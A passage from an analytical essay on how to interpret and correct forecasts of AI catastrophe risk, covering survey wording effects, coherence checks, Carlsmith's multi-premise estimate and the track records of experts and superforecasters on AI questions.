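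This approach could help in the earlier example, where two experts start from 1% and both say 4.8%, because extremizing away from 1% with a slope of 2 gives the correct 20%. But the analyst still has to choose the slope. Peker and Wilkening based their main comparisons on the range of slopes that Baron and colleagues estimated from tournament questions, so their correction for a single question still relied on known outcomes from other questions. If AI experts share nearly all their evidence, the slope should be close to 1 and the starting point hardly matters.

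A starting point near zero is also difficult to estimate. Suppose a panel's mean is 3% and the fitted line has a slope of 0.8. An intercept of 0.4% implies a starting point of 2%, and extremizing with a slope of 2 raises the forecast to 4.5%. An intercept of 0.8% implies a starting point of 4%, and the same extremizing lowers the forecast to 2.2%. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in people's predictions about others therefore reverses the correction. Peker and Wilkening excluded two science questions because the estimated starting points were below 0% or above 100%. Nearly everyone had answered those questions correctly, so the forecasts were too tightly clustered for a reliable fit.

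Published surveys can also distort the estimated starting point. If every expert predicts that others will say 5% because a well-known survey found that median, the line is flat and the estimate is 5%, whether or not anyone started there. If everyone did start from the same mistaken probability, the method moves the average away from it but does not correct the mistake.

Peker and Wilkening also constructed a case in which the method fails even with a large panel. The case has three possible situations, and some evidence is more informative about other people's forecasts than about the event. In one situation, the correct forecast is 40% and the average forecast is 46%, but the estimated starting point is 34%, so the correction raises an average that is already too high. They expect such cases to be rare.

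### One inconsistency, several explanations

Repair leaves consistent answers unchanged, even if they are all wrong. It can also make the better of two inconsistent answers worse. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death, the average answers were 58% for natural causes as a whole and 73% for the total of the parts. Least-squares repair changes both figures to 61.75%. The true share is about 90%, so the answer for the whole improves but the total for the parts gets worse. The squared error summed over the whole and each part still falls, as least-squares repair guarantees, because the error on the whole shrinks by more than the error on the parts grows.

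How an analyst should handle an inconsistency depends on its cause. Suppose a large panel's average forecast is 5.9% for each of three mutually exclusive kinds of AI catastrophe, and 7.7% for any of them happening. The three separate forecasts sum to 17.7%, which is 10 percentage points more than the forecast for any of them happening.

| Assumption | Each part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Noise affects every answer equally, as in Costello and Watts's model | 1.0% | 3.0% |
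| The whole is right and the parts are too high | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Least-squares repair | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| The parts are right and the whole is too low | 5.9% | 17.7% |

Under the noise model, the excess for three parts is twice the error rate, d, so d is 5%. Removing that noise lowers the whole from 7.7% to 3%. If noise is the cause, least-squares repair moves the whole in the wrong direction, to 10.2%. If the list instead reminded people of real dangers they had overlooked, the repair raises the whole too little.

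Giving different lists to random groups would help an analyst tell these explanations apart, because under the noise model the excess depends on how many dangers a list names, not which ones.

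## Surveys and panels on AI risk: distortions visible in the answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, gives different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers. Comparing the groups' answers reveals some distortions before any outcomes are known. When the wording and format change, the date by which these researchers expect AI to outperform humans shifts by decades. Rewording the question about extinction changes their answers much less. In a survey of the public, however, changing the response format altered the stated risk of extinction enormously.

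### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, it reaches 50% only in 2098.

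When asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 10% in 2024, up from 5% in 2023. Most of that jump comes from people's preference for round numbers. Across all three wordings of the question, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

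People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median was 5% even among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so worried volunteers are unlikely to have produced the 5%. But people who have barely thought about a question may be the most easily influenced by its format, so this result is better evidence against a skewed sample than against distorted answers.

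### Three wordings of the extinction question

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly gave each researcher in their 2023 survey one of three extinction questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| What AI might cause extinction or similar disempowerment through | Answers | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
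| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Extinction from loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. Support theory could explain this, since naming a specific cause may bring a vivid scenario to mind, but so could chance. The shares giving at least 10% differ by only four points, or about 1.7 standard errors, and because respondents favored round numbers, this small difference again doubled the median. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the loss-of-control wording, though with only about 150 people in each group.

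Adding the 100-year limit lowered the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, which is consistent because a time limit cannot make an event more likely. AI Impacts concludes that the 5% median is robust across wordings. But all three questions ask for a single probability of a named event, so they could share a distortion that comparing them would not reveal.

For a fourth question, nearly everyone in the survey instead divided 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, because the question assumed that human-level AI would exist and the category could include other terrible outcomes. The median for that category was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

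The equal-shares account predicts a gap in this direction, because an equal split gives the worst outcome 20% with five categories and 50% with two. If the evidence supports the same probability in both cases, the 7.2-point gap implies a pull, λ, of 0.24. But a pull that strong can't apply to everyone, because nobody could then answer the extinction question below 12%, and at least half the researchers did. Perhaps a minority are pulled strongly toward the middle while most are not, or perhaps people interpret the two questions differently. In either case, subtracting the same amount from every answer would be wrong.

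### Naming a year or giving a probability

Questions about dates show a much clearer effect. In 2023, half of the researchers were asked in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half were asked for the probability that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who gave years put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Researchers who gave years also predicted earlier dates in 2016 and 2022.

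Adamczewski reports the answers before any curve fitting. The table shows how far ahead the median researcher in each group placed a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Milestone and format | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, naming years | 5 years | 20 years |
| Every task, giving probabilities | 10 years | 40 years |
| Every occupation, naming years | 40 years | 70 years |
| Every occupation, giving probabilities | 50 years | More than 50 years |

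The same thing happens with questions about a single job. When asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median researcher said 50%. But when asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of researchers named 2043 or earlier.

Noise that pulls probabilities toward 50% can't explain these differences, because it doesn't change an answer of 50%. Extremizing away from 50% doesn't change one either, so it would not bring the two formats' 50% dates closer together. The periods listed in the question may suggest a normal timescale for such events, or people may find it hard to imagine the distant years that a low probability implies. The survey can't be used to tell these explanations apart or to determine which format produces better forecasts. Adamczewski suggests that expert opinion on these questions may be unstable or undefined, in which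 case there may be no fixed belief for a correction to recover.

AI Impacts combines the formats, which gives a result between those of the separate formats. That result would be accurate if the errors cancelled, but nothing in the answers indicates that they do.

### Tasks and occupations

The 56-year gap between the dates for tasks (2042) and occupations (2098) is harder to interpret. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

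If respondents understood both questions to describe the same achievement, the gap is a distortion. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause and point out that the questions differ in several ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

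That last request could make the forecast date much later. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems nearly impossible to automate will probably remember it when asked about all jobs, whereas "every task" may bring to mind typical office work. This would resemble unpacking in laboratory experiments, except that the examples draw attention to obstacles. The later date might then be more accurate, since a single task that machines can't do would prevent both milestones.

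But respondents may think of an occupation as more than a set of tasks. A judge has to be accountable, and a priest needs the trust of a congregation. The instructions were to ignore advantages that come from being human and to consider feasibility rather than adoption, but some respondents may have found that difficult. If so, their later date is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, and correcting it as a bias would be a mistake.

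AI Impacts could separate these explanations by leaving out the earlier questions about particular jobs for a random group of respondents. If that group's dates for tasks and occupations were much closer together, those questions caused most of the gap. It could also ask one group how likely it is that machines could do every task but not every occupation. High answers would show that people see a difference between the two.

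The gap matters for risk estimates that start from the date of advanced AI. Suppose an analyst assumes that such AI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 answers, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, which implies a 5% risk. The median chance that they could do every occupation within 50 years was only 10%, which implies a 1% risk. Adamczewski found seven papers that cite the survey and report either date, and six of them gave only the date for tasks.

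### A 5% risk or one in 15 million

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk generally. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median was wide, from 0.49% to 10%.

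Experts sometimes give lower probabilities than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Lowering all the experts' log-odds by a constant would bring their forecasts closer to the superforecasters' on extinction but move them further away on this smaller disaster.

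The tournament's organizers also surveyed the public and tested two ways of asking about extinction. One group was asked for a percentage and gave a median of 5%. Another group completed the phrase "1 in X" after reading the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The experiment cannot show whether the new response format or the examples caused this difference, because the second group got both. The format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, but the lightning example may have suggested that extinction should be even less likely than being struck by lightning. A better experiment would use four groups to test each format with and without examples. It should also include some examples of more likely events, to see whether people answer near the numbers they have just read.

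The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, may be an underestimate. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would imply about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction by 2100 even without new technologies. That is more than a thousand times higher. Humans are an unusual mammal, so this comparison is very rough, but it suggests that the new format may have replaced one large error with another.

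The experiment did not include experts. AI Impacts doubts that many researchers who say 5% mean a tiny probability, because a person who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation for the 5% answers, but a weaker one against the possibility that people have no settled number in mind and construct one from cues in the question.

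AI Impacts also argues that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, yet their probabilities are similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. However, people can read about AI for years without comparing its risks with those of lightning or asteroids, and people who already see a high risk are more likely to spend years on the subject. Randomizing the format in the next survey of researchers would be the simplest way to settle the matter.

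Even if the 5% median is sound, the answer format could affect the lowest answers. AI Impacts acknowledges that many responses of 0% and 1% might be better written as small fractions of a percent. Changing them would not move the median and would barely affect the mean, but it could greatly lower the geometric mean of odds.

### Checking the coherence of a panel

In the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several questions whose answers should be consistent with one another. It asked for the probability, by each of three dates, of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, both in a world where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and in one where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

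| Median expert's forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the medians for 2100 are 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause. These are in the right order, but individual experts' answers may still be incoherent. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 12% for an AI-related catastrophe, and 15%, 8% and 20%, respectively, for a catastrophe from any cause. The medians are again 10% and 15%, but the second expert's answers are incoherent because they make an AI-related catastrophe more likely than a catastrophe from any cause.

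Medians can also look incoherent even when each person's answers are coherent. In the next table, three people give probabilities for two mutually exclusive kinds of AI catastrophe and for either one happening.

| Person | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| B | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| C | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 7% |

Each person's answers add up, but the medians for the parts sum to 12%, while the median for the whole is 7%. An analyst who saw only the medians might diagnose subadditivity and "correct" answers that are already coherent. The means, 4.3% and 4.3% for the parts and 8.7% for the whole, do add up apart from rounding. But an analyst can't use the means to identify whose answers are incoherent, because one person's excess can cancel another's shortfall.

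The check therefore has to compare each person's answers with one another. The institute did something similar when it divided each respondent's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Any respondent with a share above 100% has contradicted themselves, and the institute could easily publish the number of such respondents.

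High shares can also reflect a different understanding of the question. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every threat that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. A person who counts a war planned with AI software as AI-related will give a higher share than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on what will happen.

Answers for different deadlines can also be checked for consistency. A person's probability of a catastrophe before 2100 should be at least as high as their probability of one before 2050, because any catastrophe before 2050 also happens before 2100. People who see all the deadlines together will rarely break this rule, so following it is weak evidence of careful judgement.

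The rapid-progress medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. These answers are coherent, and respondents might believe that the early years are the most dangerous. It could also be that people don't raise their answers enough for longer periods. Asking a different random group about each deadline would help to tell these explanations apart.

Forecasts for scenarios must also fit a forecast made without any scenario. For one person, the overall probability equals:

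P(catastrophe) = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given scenario)

Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 10% in those scenarios. The overall probability should be 0.6% + 2.5% + 2%, or 5.1%. If the expert directly says 7%, the scenario probabilities or the forecasts within the scenarios would have to change to match it. A direct answer of 12% would be incoherent under any scenario probabilities, because it is higher than the 10% risk in the worst scenario.

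The institute's questions about democracy include such a pair. Without a scenario, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at roughly two through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance of four or more. These answers can both be right, but someone who gives rapid progress a 20% probability, and four or more such states a 25% chance in that case, must put the overall chance of four or more at 5% or higher.

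### A predicted share reported as a probability

This last check needs each expert's probability for each scenario. The panel's 23% for rapid progress can't be used because it is the average prediction of the share of panelists who will choose that scenario. The institute corrected the figure's wording after the objection on *Introducing LEAP*.

The share of panelists an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ widely from the probability that most of them will choose it. One expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will fall between two scenarios and that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid one, which leaves no chance that most of the panel will. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect a share of 23%, which is compatible with any probability from zero to almost 46% that more than half the panel chooses the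 rapid scenario.

An analyst should therefore use 23% as the weight of the rapid scenario only if respondents gave that number as its probability.

### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Another approach is to split the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. Each probability below is the chance that a step happens by 2070, assuming the previous steps have happened.

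| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
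| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives 5.1%. Superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment later judged the same argument and arrived at a lower risk. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, when asked directly, put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%. This comparison can't show whether multiplying premises raises or lowers an estimate, because the two groups forecast to different deadlines and Carlsmith's argument counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. A fair test would randomly assign superforecasters to estimate either the six premises or the direct probability of the same event.

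Correction affects the two methods very differently. Suppose a large panel's mean answers to the premises matched Carlsmith's, and its mean direct estimate was also 5.1%. If noise or caution pulls each answer toward 50%, the correction with d = 0.05 changes the six premises to 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, which raises their product slightly to 5.6%. The same correction lowers the direct estimate to less than 0.2%. The corrected risk is therefore more than 30 times higher when calculated from the premises than when estimated directly, although both methods gave 5.1% before correction.

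This happens because most of the premises have probabilities near the middle of the scale, where the correction changes little. Asking about steps is useful because analysts have far better evidence on how people judge probabilities of 40% or 65% than on how they judge 0.1%. But small errors accumulate. If each of the six answers is too low by a tenth of its value, the product is too low by almost half.

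People may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. Someone who doubts that AI systems will cause enormous damage may still picture fairly harmless systems when asked whether, having done so, they would go on to disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, has called multiplying such underestimates the multiple-stage fallacy. The product of the premises' probabilities also covers only one route to catastrophe. A direct question about AI catastrophe includes engineered pandemics and wars, so anyone who takes those dangers seriously should give it a higher probability than they give the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument.

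The order in which an analyst multiplies and pools a panel's answers also affects the result. Suppose three forecasters assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 50% and 50%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. To report what the typical forecaster believes, the analyst should multiply each person's answers before pooling.

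### Whether to ask for a probability at all

Some critics think these numbers are too poorly grounded to be worth correcting. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy research centre, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die with one star and two blank faces visible and three faces hidden. Someone who goes by the visible faces would put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one.

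Lohn calls the one sixth Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the four sixths Plausibility, meaning what is left after removing the evidence against it. For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The corresponding probability is C/(C + N).

An expert who says 25% might therefore have strong evidence (C at 25%, N at 75% and no ignorance) or hardly any (C at 0.1%, N at 0.3% and ignorance at 99.6%). Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics gave extinction a 0.1% chance and a more worried group gave it 25%. The two groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. Knowing this would help an official, because it would show that the groups need to discuss what makes a catastrophe unlikely.

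Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask experts how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how certain they are that it won't. He concedes that these answers would also be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them.

The extra questions could also distort the answers. If people lean toward equal shares, three categories would pull each answer toward one third. With a pull of 0.2, the expert with little evidence would report about 6.7% for C and 6.9% for N instead of 0.1% and 0.3%. The probability calculated from these answers would be 49%, about twice the expert's actual belief of 25%. The expert would still report 86% for ignorance, so the official would learn that the expert knows little, but should not use the ratio of C to N.

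Pooling the answers raises another problem. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An analyst who has only the two original numbers can't choose between these results, which is a good reason to ask the extra questions. All these results also assume that the experts are independent, and people who have read the same arguments are not.

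A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no valid method for predicting such events. AI Impacts replies that governments already act on guesses when they decide whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. The surveys have also disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which required very little precision. Even if every answer above 10% were several times too high, many researchers would still give extinction a probability that no government would accept from a power station. Deciding how much to spend on prevention requires a more exact number, and AI Impacts itself advises treating the survey's figures as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis.

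## How accurate forecasters have been on AI questions

In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks but far too low on AI companies' revenue. These results are a poor basis for correcting risk estimates. Most of these outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so they amount to very few independent tests, and forecasters' short-run accuracy has shown no link with their views on long-run risk.

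### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

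| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50%, would have made both groups' forecasts worse. Doubling the log odds (a slope of 2) would have lowered the superforecasters' forecast from 9.3% to 1.0% for the MATH benchmark and from 2.3% to 0.06% for the olympiad.

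Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general expectation of faster change, rather than only to knowledge of AI.

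Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps much with forecasting extinction, because there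 is no trend to extend and predicting no change means forecasting a probability of zero.

Forecasts in earlier contests were also too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI systems' scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress, that forecasters did so again in a follow-up for 2023, and that experts' forecasts were lower still. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt, himself an expert, and from the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, while superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

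### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization, analysed the results with the survey's organizers. Half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

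| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
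| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two opposite errors roughly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those given after it was about 10% above.

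Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But revenue grew 4.8 times, while tripling was at the high end of the growth rates participants mentioned. Someone who assumed that revenue would triple from the correct $6.4 billion would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was 60% for an increase from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same increase in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for an increase from medium to high in help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mainly to participants underestimating how much models could help people without expertise.

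Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it varied from 57.7% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These figures are less informative than they look, because each compares more than 100 people's ranges with a single outcome. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, many of the ranges that missed would have contained the answer.

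Some well-known public predictions for the same year were much too high. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. People who post bold predictions are not a representative sample, but their errors show that some forecasters' probabilities would need to be lowered instead.

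### Experts overtaken in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has also underestimated AI on some questions. In a survey from November to December 2025, its median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

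A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get at least five right about 5% of the time. Several models take the test and the highest score counts, so luck could explain part of the result. The reader also noted that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than that total.

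The organization METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest tasks that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That result was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

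In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated that language models would match superforecasters' accuracy in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. At the time, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

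The institute announced parity in July 2026, but critics dispute the claim. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that 442 forecasters scored worse on these questions than the price they saw, and that none reliably beat it. A system that copied the price would therefore rank near the top. Good Judgment also rejects the claim in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer.

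### One surprise counted many times

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores tend to be right or wrong together. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. An analyst who fits a correction curve to such forecasts therefore has much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would provide.

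Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI progress is fast over some period. If it is fast, AI systems have a 65% chance of reaching each of 20 benchmark targets. If it is slow, they have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows these probabilities, but not which pace will occur, should give each target a probability of 20%. Over many such periods, this forecaster would be perfectly calibrated.

In any single period, however, AI systems will reach about 13 of the 20 targets if progress is fast and about one if it is slow. An analyst who fits a curve to that period would conclude that forecasts of 20% should be raised to 65% if progress was fast, or lowered to 5% if it was slow. Either change would make the forecasts worse, because they needed no correction.

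The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would estimate the event rate equally well. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, ρ, and there are n questions, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation in this example is 0.42, which is the variance of the targets' probability between fast and slow periods (0.0675) divided by 0.2 × 0.8. The effective number for 20 questions is therefore 20/(1 + 19 × 0.42), or about 2.2. With 100 questions it would be 2.3, and adding more questions about the same period could never raise it above 2.4. The analyst needs forecasts from more periods, or about subjects that don't depend on the pace of AI.

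Correlation also affects how surprising the tournament's results were. If the four AI outcomes were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. If the outcomes depended entirely on the pace of progress, it could be as high as 2.3%, the forecast for the least likely outcome. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The results are still evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

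### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks. If the most accurate forecasters had given unusually high or low estimates of extinction risk, an analyst might have moved the whole panel's estimate toward theirs.

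This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because 38 questions, some of them closely related, measure a person's skill poorly. If skill had a true correlation of 0.4 with risk estimates but explained only a tenth of the variation in people's scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.13, too small to be statistically significant among 169 people. The score also combines questions about AI, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone who understands one of these subjects may not understand the others.

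In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

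### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Forecasts about world politics have a longer record. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged where borders would change or regions secede.

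The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The last column shows the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave that share as the probability of each one.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Average forecast minus that share | Brier score | Score from always stating that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | +2 points | 0.03 | 0.02 |
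| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0 points | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | +6 points | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | −3 points | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | −1 point | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | −3 points | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Average forecasts were within a few points of the truth even after 25 years, but forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. Lowering every long-range forecast to correct the nuclear ones would have made the border forecasts worse.

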